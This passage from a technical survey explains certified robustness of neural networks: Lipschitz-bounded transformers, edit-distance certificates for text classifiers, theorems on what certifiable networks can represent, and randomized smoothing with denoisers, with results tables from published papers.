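On a small task, enforcing a bound on sensitivity did not seem to hurt performance. A transformer with about 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 reached a loss of 1.29 on Shakespeare's text, compared with 1.47 for a larger published model. Newhouse and colleagues caution that the published model may not have been tuned carefully.

They then moved to internet text and 145 million parameters, starting from a public contest to train a network of this kind as fast as possible. Accuracy in this table is the share of next tokens that the network predicts correctly:

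| Network | Cap on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Loss | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest network | None | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 3.280 | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer design | None | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 4.130 | 61 |
| Spectral normalization | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 5.047 | 14 |
| Soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 3.567 | 292 |
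| Spectral normalization | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 3.280 | 160 |

With a bound of 10, accuracy falls from 39.4% to 21.2%. The contest network's loss is equivalent to choosing among about 27 equally likely tokens, and the bounded network's to choosing among about 156. Matching the contest network required a cap of 16 and four times as much training text. The contest network's training recipe was highly optimized, though, and an earlier, less optimized network needed 8.9 billion tokens to reach the same loss.

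The bound grows so fast because it multiplies together a factor from every layer. For a feed-forward block, the factor is the product of the norms of its two weight matrices, divided by 1.1289. Capping each norm at 1 limits the factor to 0.89, while a cap of 16 allows up to 227. Larger weights also allow larger activations, which make attention more sensitive.

A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to give a useful certificate. Suppose the top token's score leads the runner-up's by 10, which makes the top token about 22,000 times as likely. Dividing the lead by the bound gives 10⁻²⁶³, and constant factors in the exact formula make the certified radius even smaller. That is far below the smallest positive number float32 can represent, about 10⁻⁴⁵, while replacing one token with another can change an embedding by up to 2 in RMS. Even with a bound of 10, certifying a change of size 1 would require a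 lead of at least 10.

The true Lipschitz constant is probably far below 10²⁶⁴. No activation in this network exceeded 160 on a batch of 393,000 tokens, so Newhouse and colleagues conclude that it operates far from the worst case. But the batch was ordinary text, not adversarial text. Small activations also don't imply low sensitivity, since a function that only outputs 0 or 1 can still switch between them after a tiny change in its input. The contrast with the baseline's maximum of 148,480 is also partly due to the choice of baseline. Another unconstrained network, with 37.4% accuracy, had a maximum activation of only 1,464.

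The small activations suggest a practical benefit. The capped networks trained stably without layer normalization, while the same design without caps failed to train. Small activations might also suit chips that calculate with few digits.

This appears to remain the largest language model trained under an enforced Lipschitz bound. Bounding an existing model after training is no easier. *BlockCert* (2025) reports that proving a Lipschitz constant of 1 for all the blocks of real transformers is not currently possible, and gives local bounds only for selected feed-forward layers of the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama.

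### What counts as a small change to a text

The distances used to certify images also work for embeddings, but almost all points near a token's embedding correspond to no token. If the certified radius is smaller than the distance to the nearest other token's embedding, the certificate covers only the original text.

Word substitution is closer to what an attacker can do. The specification lists acceptable replacements for each word, and the classifier must give the same answer for every combination. A sentence with 20 replaceable words and five choices for each has 5²⁰ versions, or about 95 trillion, but interval bounds can cover them all at once. This works only if the lists are short. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) points out that if any character could replace any other, the intervals would cover every text of the same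 length. Intervals also require a fixed length, so they can't handle insertions or deletions.

Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, counts the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. Abad Rocamora and colleagues adapted Lipschitz bounds to it by using a related distance that also applies to the lists of numbers inside a network. They divide each layer's output by its constant, so that one edit can change the gap between two scores by at most 1. A lead of 2.4 then certifies the answer against any two edits. In this table, the exact figures come from trying every possible single edit, and each row shows the version of the method that certified the most texts against one edit:

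| Task | Clean accuracy | Certified, one edit | Exact, one edit | Certified, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 74.80% | 38.80% | 62.07% | 13.93% |
| Film review sentences (SST-2) | 69.69% | 18.69% | 45.22% | 1.83% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 74.57% | 31.37% | 67.43% | 5.90% |
| Fake news | 98.00% | 91.33% | 92.00% | 75.33% |

The fake-news results come from only 50 texts. On the other three tasks, the certificates do not cover many answers that no single edit can change. Certifying a news text takes about 0.01 seconds, whereas trying up to 85,686 variants takes 29 seconds. Trying every pair of edits would take far too long.

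The constraint also lowers accuracy on unaltered text. On a validation set of film review sentences, one unconstrained network scored 87.2% and the constrained version 66.6%, while always giving the same answer would score 55.7%. All these classifiers have a single convolutional layer. Abad Rocamora and colleagues list several obstacles to extending the method to transformers. One is that a typo can change how a tokenizer splits a word, and no method yet bounds that effect. *CERT-ED* (2024) instead obtains edit-distance certificates by adding random noise to the text.

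Edit distance is also a poor measure of difference in meaning. "The drug is now safe" and "the drug is not safe" differ by one letter, so a certificate for one edit would guarantee the same answer to both.

### Certified transformers in 2025 and 2026

The transformers with the best Lipschitz certificates on images have given up attention. Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025), in *LipShiFT*, replaced it with an operation that shifts some channels of the image, much as LipNeXt later did. Their main network has 49 million parameters. They compare it with CertViT (2023), which has 41 to 91 million parameters and uses distance-based attention, and with the convolutional LiResNet. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, in percent:

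| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CertViT, with attention | 75.1 / 33.1 | 46.2 / 9.1 | 36.3 / 2.3 |
| LipShiFT, without attention | 73.6 / 65.2 | 44.5 / 35.8 | 36.2 / 28.1 |
| LiResNet (2024 version), convolutional | 87.0 / 78.1 | 62.1 / 50.1 | 48.4 / 37.0 |

LipShiFT's clean accuracy is about the same as CertViT's, but its certified accuracy is about twice as high on CIFAR-10, four times as high on CIFAR-100 and twelve times as high on Tiny ImageNet. Its certified accuracy is still 9 to 14 points lower than LiResNet's. LipShiFT's certificates may also slightly overstate its robustness, because Menon and colleagues multiply the computed Lipschitz constant by one minus the dropout rate, the share of values that training randomly sets to zero. That is valid only if the finished network shrinks its values by the same factor, and standard dropout in PyTorch,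 the software they used, does not do this. Brau and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that they knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

Bounding a single attention head (one query-key-value unit) over a limited set of inputs is a more precise way to handle attention. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) shows that the difficulty comes from the product of queries and keys rather than from softmax. If the query is fixed and each entry of the other tokens can vary within a range, an algorithm can compute the exact worst case in polynomial time. If the query varies too, the problem is NP-hard even with two tokens. It is efficiently solvable again if each token can only be replaced by others from a list, which is closer to how text changes.

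For the hard case, Ataei replaces the products with new variables and solves a larger but easier optimization problem. Halving the perturbation radius halves the range of the head's output but cuts the bound's possible error to about a quarter, so the bound becomes relatively more precise as the radius shrinks. The bounds were tighter than CROWN's on all 144 heads of the smallest GPT-2, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Each certificate covers only one head and small changes to the lists of numbers it takes as input, so it does not yet show how much the whole model's answer can change.

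Weaker certificates exist for much larger language models. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on classification tasks in which the first generated token is the answer. They bound how far a score is likely to move when a prompt changes at random, for example through typos or different formatting. One version of the bound, which needs no Lipschitz constant, is the average shift in the score plus ten standard deviations, for a single prompt at 99% confidence. An attacker can still search for the rare change that moves the score beyond this bound.

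## What certifiable networks can and cannot represent

On all but the easiest tasks, certifiable networks have been less accurate than ordinary ones. This could be because no better network of the same kind exists, because better ones would have to be enormous, or because training fails to find them. Most theorems in this area are about existence. The positive ones show that if the categories are far enough apart for the chosen radius, there is a certifiable network that classifies every input correctly, with a certificate for each answer. Several impossibility theorems do not contradict this result, though they may seem to, because they set stricter requirements than certified accuracy does.

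### A Lipschitz bound limits margins, not decisions

*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) shows that a bound on sensitivity doesn't limit how complicated a classifier can be. If a network has Lipschitz constant L, dividing all its scores by L gives a function with constant 1. Such rescaling changes neither the network's answers nor its vulnerability to attack.

The margin shrinks, however. For the image that Brau and colleagues examined, ResNet-56's margin would fall from 10.2 to at most 0.099. In a plain ReLU network, dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm and adjusting the biases to match makes every layer 1-Lipschitz without changing the answers, but the margins are usually even smaller.

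The argument works only when the order of the scores is all that matters. For example, no 1-Lipschitz network can output x² for all x between −10 and 10, because x² has a slope of 20 at x = 10.

For any decision boundary there is also a best 1-Lipschitz function, the signed distance. Its value is the distance from an image to the nearest point where the answer changes, positive for one category and negative for the other. Moving an image by r changes this value by at most r, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. Béthune and colleagues point out that the certified radius then equals the distance to the closest adversarial example, which no certified radius can exceed. If two categories are always at least 1 apart, a boundary midway between them gives every image a certified radius of at least 0.5.

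### Building the functions out of layers

A network has to build the signed distance from 1-Lipschitz layers, and with ReLU this fails even for |x|. The usual formula is |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer, which maps x to (x, −x), has norm √2, and so does the second, which adds the two ReLU outputs. Scaling both layers down to norm 1 gives |x|/2, which halves every certified radius.

Anil, Lucas and Grosse proved in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (2018) that no arrangement of such layers avoids the loss. Suppose every weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1 and the output has slope 1 almost everywhere, as |x| and signed distances do. The slope of the output is a product of the weight matrices and the slopes of the ReLUs, which are 1 when a ReLU is on and 0 when it is off. No layer can lengthen this product, so it can end with length 1 only if no layer shortens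 it. A ReLU that is off removes its part of the product, so every neuron that affects the output must stay on, which makes the network linear.

Sorting solves the problem because it preserves length. The first layer turns x into (x/√2, −x/√2), which has the same length as x. Sorting puts the larger number first, giving (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2). The last layer subtracts the second number from the first and divides by √2, which gives exactly |x|.

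Anil and colleagues then showed that sorting networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a closed and bounded region. They used a variant of a classical result, the Stone–Weierstrass theorem. It says that a set of 1-Lipschitz functions can approximate all the others if it meets two conditions:

- For any two functions in the set, their maximum and their minimum are also in the set.
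- For any two points, and any two values that differ by no more than the distance between the points, some function in the set takes those values there.

To see why this is enough, choose a target function and an error ε, and fix a point x. For every other point y, the second condition supplies a function that matches the target at both x and y, so near y it is above the target minus ε. Finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover the region. The maximum of the corresponding functions is above the target minus ε everywhere and still matches the target at x, so near x it is also below the target plus ε. Repeating this for enough points x to cover the region and taking the minimum of the results gives a function within ε of the target everywhere.

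Sorting networks meet the second condition with a single linear layer. They meet the first because running two networks side by side and sorting their outputs gives the maximum and the minimum. However, the proof requires the absolute weights in each row after the first layer to add up to at most 1. The most accurate image networks use orthogonal matrices instead, and feeding one input to two such networks side by side can stretch it by a factor of √2. Anil and colleagues left the orthogonal case open, though in their experiments they found no 1-Lipschitz function that such networks failed to approximate.

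### Residual connections and transformers

ReLU can also do the sorting if a residual connection preserves what it would otherwise delete. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, studied layers of the form

x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b)

where W has a spectral norm of at most 1 and τ is between 0 and 2. Because the layer subtracts its correction and uses the same W twice, it amounts to a step downhill on a convex, or bowl-shaped, function. Two points that take such a step never end up further apart. With τ = 2, b = 0 and W = (−1/√2, 1/√2), the layer turns (2, 5) into (5, 2) and leaves (5, 2) alone, so it sorts.

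With unlimited width and depth, these networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output. That theorem limits the sensitivity of the whole network, but not the norm of the first layer by itself. In practice, developers constrain the first layer too, and Murari and colleagues say their theory does not cover this.

Their second theorem has explicit limits on every layer and needs a width of only d + 3 for d inputs, or 3,075 for a CIFAR-10 image. It uses the fact that every piecewise linear function is a maximum of minimums of linear functions. The network carries the input unchanged in d of each layer's units and uses the other three to compute one linear piece at a time and keep the running minimum and maximum. Every additional piece requires another layer, so a function with many pieces needs a deep network.

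Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, extended the first theorem to attention. Their attention layer subtracts a weighted average of the other tokens' values from each token, and uses one matrix for both the weights and the values. This is again a step downhill on a convex function. If the step is small enough, the output is 1-Lipschitz in the token being updated, however long the text is. The output also has a finite Lipschitz constant in the context (the collection of all tokens), where the distance between two contexts is the average distance the tokens of one must move to produce the other. They proved that such transformers can approximate any single-output function that obeys the same two limits.

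The theorem doesn't yet lead to certified language models. A language model outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary, but the theorem covers only a single score. Its proof doesn't extend to multiple scores because lists of numbers have no natural maximum. Another obstacle is that the permitted step size depends on how large the tokens' values can become at each layer, which Furuya and colleagues say is hard to estimate.

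### Three points on a line

To be certified with interval arithmetic, a network has to be easy to bound as well as accurate. Mirman and colleagues considered three points on a line, with 0 in one category and −2 and 2 in the other, where a positive output stands for the category of 0. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so no classifier can be robust beyond a radius of 1 at all three. They proved that no ReLU network, whatever its size or shape, allows interval arithmetic to prove robustness at every radius below 1 for all three points.

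Consider these networks, one for each value of k:

f(x) = 1 − k·ReLU(x − 1 + 1/k) − k·ReLU(−x − 1 + 1/k)

These networks all change their answer exactly at −1 and 1, so their true robust radius is 1 at every point. With k = 1, the network computes 1 − |x|. For x between −r and r, interval arithmetic puts each ReLU in [0, r] and the output in [1 − 2r, 1], although the true minimum is 1 − r. Interval arithmetic therefore proves robustness at 0 only for radii below 0.5.

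With k = 10, both neurons stay off until x is 0.9 away from zero, so at a radius of 0.9 the intervals are exact and the output is 1. The lower bound stays positive up to a radius of 0.95, or 0.995 with k = 100. (At −2 and 2, the intervals are exact for every radius below 1.) Increasing k brings this limit as close to 1 as one likes, but no network can keep the lower bound positive for every radius below 1. This is because the output has to be 0 at both −1 and 1, and Mirman and colleagues show that if a network gives the same output at two points, interval arithmetic cannot exclude that output on some slightly shorter interval between them.

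So the theorem concerns only radii just short of the boundary. Mirman and colleagues present it as an explanation of the accuracy gap, but this doesn't follow, because researchers measure certified accuracy at a fixed radius. For example, at a radius of 0.9, the network with k = 10 already has a proof for all three points.

The other theorem does apply at a fixed radius, but only to networks with one hidden layer. The points lie at 2, 4, 6 and so on, in alternating categories, and the network must output exactly 1 or −1 at each point. No such network can have interval proofs for nine or more points at a radius of 0.5, or for 25 or more at a radius of 0.1.

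A second hidden layer removes this obstacle. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, use two ReLUs in a row to make a step, such as

1 − ReLU(1 − 5·ReLU(x − 0.9))

This function is 0 up to x = 0.9, rises to 1 at x = 1.1 and stays there. For x between 1.1 and 2.9, the inner part, 5·ReLU(x − 0.9), lies in [1, 10], so the outer ReLU receives only numbers from −9 to 0. It therefore outputs 0, and the interval for the step is exactly [1, 1]. A network can classify any number of points on the line by adding one step in each gap between the permitted regions, alternating upward and downward steps. Every step is constant on every region, so interval arithmetic makes no error.

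*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* proves a version for any continuous function with any number of inputs. The proof divides the function's range into thin slices and builds a subnetwork for each slice that outputs 1 where the function's value is well above the slice and 0 where it is well below. Adding up the slices approximates the function. On any box of inputs, only slices near the ends of the function's true range on that box add error, so the interval bounds are within a chosen δ of that range. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends this to many activation functions other than ReLU.

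If the ℓ∞ boxes around images of different categories do not overlap, some continuous function equals 1 on all boxes of one category and −1 on all the others. By the theorem, there is then a network with δ = 0.5 that has an interval proof for every image. That network may be hard to find. Mirman and colleagues note that converting an arbitrary network into a form that intervals can analyse is NP-hard.

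### The limits of convex relaxations

Intervals are the simplest kind of convex relaxation, which makes bounds easy to compute by replacing the bent graph of ReLU with a larger region without dents. The tightest such region for a single neuron is a triangle. If the neuron's input z lies between −1 and 1, the triangle allows every output that is at least 0, at least z and at most (z + 1)/2.

Baader and colleagues asked which functions a ReLU network can represent so that the computed bounds equal the true range on every box of inputs. Their test case was max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1. The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of x₂ + (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1, although the true maximum is 1. They proved that no finite ReLU network for this function has exact triangle bounds on every box. In any such network, there is a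 point on the line x₁ = x₂ near which neurons switch only on that line, and there the whole network reduces to the formula above. The result is surprising because the maximum is easy to bound directly. It rises with both inputs, so its values at two corners of a box give its range.

A multi-neuron relaxation gives tighter bounds by constraining a neuron together with other values in the same layer. Here it bounds ReLU(x₁ − x₂) above by 1 − x₂, so the sum is at most 1. This table shows whether networks with exact bounds can represent all piecewise linear functions of each type. The last entry for multi-neuron bounds comes from *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024), and the rest come from Baader and colleagues.

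| Bounds | One input, only rising or only falling | One input, convex (such as \|x\|) | One input, any shape | Several inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Yes | No | No | No |
| Triangle | Yes | Yes | Open in 2023 | No |
| Multi-neuron | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for one chosen region of inputs |

The "no" entries are compatible with the positive interval theorem because they apply only to exact bounds, while the theorem allows an error of δ. A classifier rarely needs exact bounds. If the correct category leads by 0.4, a bound that is off by 0.3 still proves the answer.

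The positive result for several inputs is also of limited practical use, because its proof adds a few layers that clip the network's output to its true minimum and maximum. Finding those two numbers already requires solving the verification problem.

For networks not designed for verification, even the strongest relaxations can fail badly. Mao and colleagues give an example in which the first layers can output pairs such as (2, 0) and (0, 2) but never (1, 1). A convex region that contains the first two pairs must also contain their midpoint, (1, 1). The remaining layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, whose true minimum over the possible pairs is 1. At (1, 1) it is 0, so the relaxation's lower bound is at most 0. Scaling up the last layer's weights makes the error arbitrarily large. Considering several layers together doesn't remove the problem, because for any fixed fraction of the layers short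 of all of them, a network with enough extra layers that do nothing produces the same error. Mao and colleagues had all their proofs checked in the proof language Lean.

Complete verifiers avoid the limits of relaxations by splitting queries into cases. These limits therefore restrict fast proofs and training losses, but they do not cap the certified accuracy a slower verifier could establish.

### Size, data and training

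The existence proofs don't usefully estimate how large a network must be. The maximum-and-minimum argument needs enough neighbourhoods to cover every possible input, and their number can grow exponentially with the number of input values. The resulting size is only an upper bound on what is needed, and a task like CIFAR-10 may need a far smaller network.

Depth is one known difference from ordinary networks. *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (2019) notes that ordinary networks can approximate any continuous function with two layers, but that nobody had proved any fixed number is enough under a Lipschitz constraint. For exact representation, *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) cites a limit of about log₂(d + 1) layers for an ordinary ReLU network with d inputs, which is 12 layers for a CIFAR-10 image. The paper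 looks for similar results for sorting networks.

An experiment by Anil and colleagues shows how much size and training can matter when existence is not in doubt. They trained 1-Lipschitz networks to learn cone-shaped functions of slope 1, with a perfect result scoring 1:

| Activation | 128 inputs, depth 3 | 128 inputs, depth 7 | 512 inputs, depth 3 | 512 inputs, depth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
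| MinMax (sorts pairs) | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Sorting the whole layer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Repeated MinMax layers can sort a list of any length, so the networks in the last two rows can represent the same functions if they are deep enough. Yet the MinMax networks fell well short with 512 inputs, though greater depth helped. Sorting the whole layer worked better here, but Anil and colleagues found that such networks were often harder to train.

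The choice of loss also affects accuracy. With two categories, the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−τf)), where the margin f is positive if the answer is correct and τ, the temperature, is normally 1. A 1-Lipschitz network can't bring this loss close to zero just by increasing its weights. At f = 0.3, the loss is still 0.55, not far below the 0.69 of a coin toss. Training therefore continues to push margins wider, even if some difficult images end up misclassified. With τ = 100, the loss at f = 0.3 is practically zero, so training can focus on the images that are still misclassified.

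By tuning such settings, Béthune and colleagues got 88.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a 1-Lipschitz network with only 0.4 million parameters. Hu and colleagues' LipNeXt network, which was trained for large margins without generated images, got 85.0% with 256 million parameters. Another of Béthune and colleagues' 1-Lipschitz networks learned random labels for CIFAR-100 images with 99.96% accuracy, so the constraint did not prevent it from fitting arbitrary categories. But at very low temperatures, training maximizes the average margin, and Béthune and colleagues prove that for some pairs of categories that do not overlap, the solution with the largest average margin is barely more accurate than guessing.

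They also argue that, with a suitable margin, a 1-Lipschitz network can be any size without risk of overfitting. Their proof bounds the number of images to which 1-Lipschitz functions could fit every possible labelling with that margin. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the network, but for images with 3,072 values and a margin of 36/255, it is a number with more than 5,000 digits. Real datasets have far fewer images than that, so the proof doesn't rule out overfitting in practice, and Hu and colleagues saw signs of it when they enlarged LipNeXt without adding images.

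Baader and colleagues suggest that training with tighter bounds than intervals would give it more suitable networks to find. A convex function of one input that changes slope 20 times has 2²⁰, or about a million, simple network encodings for which triangle bounds are exact. If CROWN always uses the flat lower line for ReLU, its bounds are exact for only one of the simplest encodings. This supports using tighter bounds in training, if training can overcome the jumps and strong nonlinearity that have made them perform worse than intervals.

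The theorems therefore rule out one explanation of the accuracy gap, at least for image classifiers. Neither a Lipschitz bound nor the need for interval proofs makes accurate classification impossible when categories are more than twice the radius apart. If they are closer, some loss is unavoidable for every classifier, certified or not. None of these results shows how large a network must be to close the gap on a real task, or that training could find such a network.

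## Certifying an unrestricted network by adding noise

Randomized smoothing runs an ordinary classifier on many noisy copies of an input and certifies the majority vote. It works whatever layers the classifier has, so there is no need to find a network that is both accurate and easy to certify. On ImageNet, this gives much higher certified accuracy than the best 1-Lipschitz networks. But each certificate takes thousands of runs, and accuracy falls as the noise grows.

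### From a vote to a safe radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the method its standard form. It uses Gaussian noise, which shifts every pixel value by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so σ = 0.5 means a typical shift of half the range from black to white. The method has four steps:

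1. The base network classifies 100 noisy copies of the image, and the most frequent category becomes the candidate answer.
2. The network classifies a fresh batch of noisy copies, often 10,000 or 100,000, and the program counts the votes for the candidate.
3. From this count, the program computes a lower bound p on the true probability that a noisy copy gets the candidate answer. The bound is correct with a chosen confidence, usually 99.9%.
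4. If p is above 0.5, the program certifies the answer within an ℓ2 radius of σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise it abstains.

Here Φ(z) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and the network labels 9,000 of 10,000 noisy copies "cat". At 99.9% confidence, the true probability of that label is at least 0.890. Φ⁻¹(0.890) is about 1.23, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.23, or about 0.61. If the network had labeled only 100 copies, 90 of them "cat", the lower bound would be 0.775 and the radius 0.38.

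The certificate applies to the majority vote, which Cohen and colleagues call the smoothed classifier. The base network on its own is as easy to fool as before.

### Why the vote changes slowly

A base network can give different answers for two almost identical images. The vote shares can't change so abruptly, because the noisy copies of the two images come from almost the same distribution. Suppose the input is a single number and the base classifier answers "cat" above 0 and "dog" below it. Its answer jumps at 0, but the probability of a "cat" vote at x is Φ(x/σ), which rises gradually. Applying Φ⁻¹ and multiplying by σ gives x, which is exactly the distance to the boundary.

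Cohen and colleagues showed that this simple classifier is the worst case. Suppose an attacker changes the image by δ. Of all base classifiers with a given vote share p, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Its vote share falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p). In the cat example, a change of length 0.3 leaves a vote share of at least 0.735.

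A later result that they cite puts this in terms of Lipschitz constants. For any base network, the function σ·Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is 1-Lipschitz, where p(x) is the true vote share at x. Smoothing is therefore another way to build a 1-Lipschitz function, without constraining the layers. But nobody can compute p(x) exactly for a neural network, so users have to estimate it by sampling.

### Removing the noise before classifying

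The theorem holds for any base network, but the radius is useful only if the network recognizes noisy images. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained theirs on noisy images. At a radius of 0.5, their ResNet-50 had 49% certified accuracy and 67% clean accuracy on ImageNet. At a radius of 1, with the best σ, it had 37% certified accuracy and 57% clean accuracy. No other certified method worked on full-size ImageNet photographs at the time.

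*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) introduced a way to certify classifiers that were already trained. An ordinary ResNet-50 had only 4% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. Adding a denoiser, a second network that removes the noise before the image reaches the classifier, raised this to 33%. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and classifier together count as one base network. The researchers trained the denoiser to preserve the classifier's answer as well as the pixels. When they treated the ResNet-50 as a black box and trained the denoiser on other networks, certified accuracy was 31%. The black-box approach also let them certify commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai without access to the underlying networks.

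Diffusion models, image generators that learn to remove Gaussian noise of many strengths, turned out to be much better denoisers. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) combined a public diffusion model of 552 million parameters with a public classifier of 305 million, without retraining either. The classifier alone has 88.6% clean accuracy. The paper uses a single denoising step because the usual sequence of many random steps adds sharp new details that can make the image look like something else.

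This table shows their certified accuracy on ImageNet, in percent:

| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

The zeros come from the limited number of samples. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same answer, we can conclude only that p is at least 0.9993, which limits the radius to 3.2σ, or 0.8 for σ = 0.25. Doubling this limit to 6.4σ would take about 90 billion copies per image.

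Carlini and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier on denoised images and reached 79.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.25 and 65.5% at 0.5, with 91.2% clean accuracy.

### Progress since 2025

Recent work has tried to avoid the choice of a single σ, since small σ favours clean accuracy and large σ allows large radii. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, use one smoothed network to pick σ for each image and a second to classify it. They prove that this is valid if the choice of σ also stays the same within the certified radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii, and their chances of error add up. The table gives their ImageNet results:

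| Method | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Multiscale, an earlier adaptive method | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual smoothing | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

Dual smoothing improves on the earlier adaptive method at radii from 0.5 to 1.5, but a fixed σ of 0.5, with the 2022 models, is still better than both at those radii. The main benefit of dual smoothing is that one system can certify both small and large radii without losing much clean accuracy.

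*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) addresses the denoiser's mistakes instead. When a diffusion model misjudges the noise, the image it produces differs from the classifier's training images. The method searches for noise that causes the most misleading errors and trains the classifier on the resulting images. The paper reports record certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

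### Comparison with deterministic certificates

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) smoothed a noise-trained ResNet-50 at the small radius common in work on 1-Lipschitz networks. The table compares this and other smoothing results with those from deterministic certificates. Each result gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Dataset and radius | Smoothed network | Result | Deterministic method | Result |
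|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ℓ2, 0.14 | ResNet-50, σ = 0.5 | 60.0 / 56.1 | LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 57.0 / 41.2 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2, 1 | Diffusion denoiser, σ = 0.5 | 77.1 / 54.3 | LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 41.0 / 22.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 2/255 | Diffusion denoiser, σ = 0.25 | 85.9 / 63.8 | SABR, retuned | 82.0 / 64.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Dual smoothing | 70.5 / 8.8 | SortNet | 54.8 / 40.4 |

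On ImageNet, smoothing leads in certified accuracy by 15 points at the small radius and 32 at the large one. On CIFAR-10 in the ℓ2 norm, the difference is small. The largest LipNeXt network for that dataset has 81.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14, while Carlini and colleagues' fine-tuned system has 79.3% at the larger radius of 0.25.

The certified accuracies for smoothing in the two ℓ∞ rows are lower bounds, because they come from ℓ2 certificates. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ change of 2/255 is an ℓ2 change of at most 0.43, so a certificate with a radius of 0.5 covers it. Smoothing therefore matches the best certified training at 2/255. At 8/255, the ℓ2 change can reach 1.74, and few images have a certificate that large.

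This conversion gets worse as images grow, because the factor is the square root of the number of values. For an ImageNet photograph, 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm means an ℓ2 change of 12.2. With 10,000 unanimous votes, certifying this would require σ = 3.8, nearly four times the range from black to white. Better analysis of the votes can't certify a larger radius, because Cohen and colleagues proved that for any change longer than the certified radius, some base classifier with the same vote share would give a different answer. They also point out that larger images remain recognizable under more noise, which partly offsets the problem.

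### Error probability, abstention and computing time

At 99.9% confidence, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. Hu and colleagues consider this too high for security-critical uses. However, reducing the chance to one in a billion would take only three to four times as many samples for about the same radius, and Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy depends little on the confidence level. The number of samples needed even at 99.9% confidence is a bigger obstacle.

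Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph, using 100,000 noisy copies of it on a 2018 graphics processor. At that speed, certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take 64 days, and they certified only 500. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 system processes 825 noisy copies per second, so each certificate takes about two minutes.

Predicting without a certificate takes much less computation. With 100 samples, Cohen and colleagues' system took 0.15 seconds per photograph and had 65% accuracy, but it abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close to decide with so few samples. An attacker can also cause abstentions by changing an image, even within the certified radius, so that the top category's vote share is close to one half. The system then abstains instead of giving a wrong answer.

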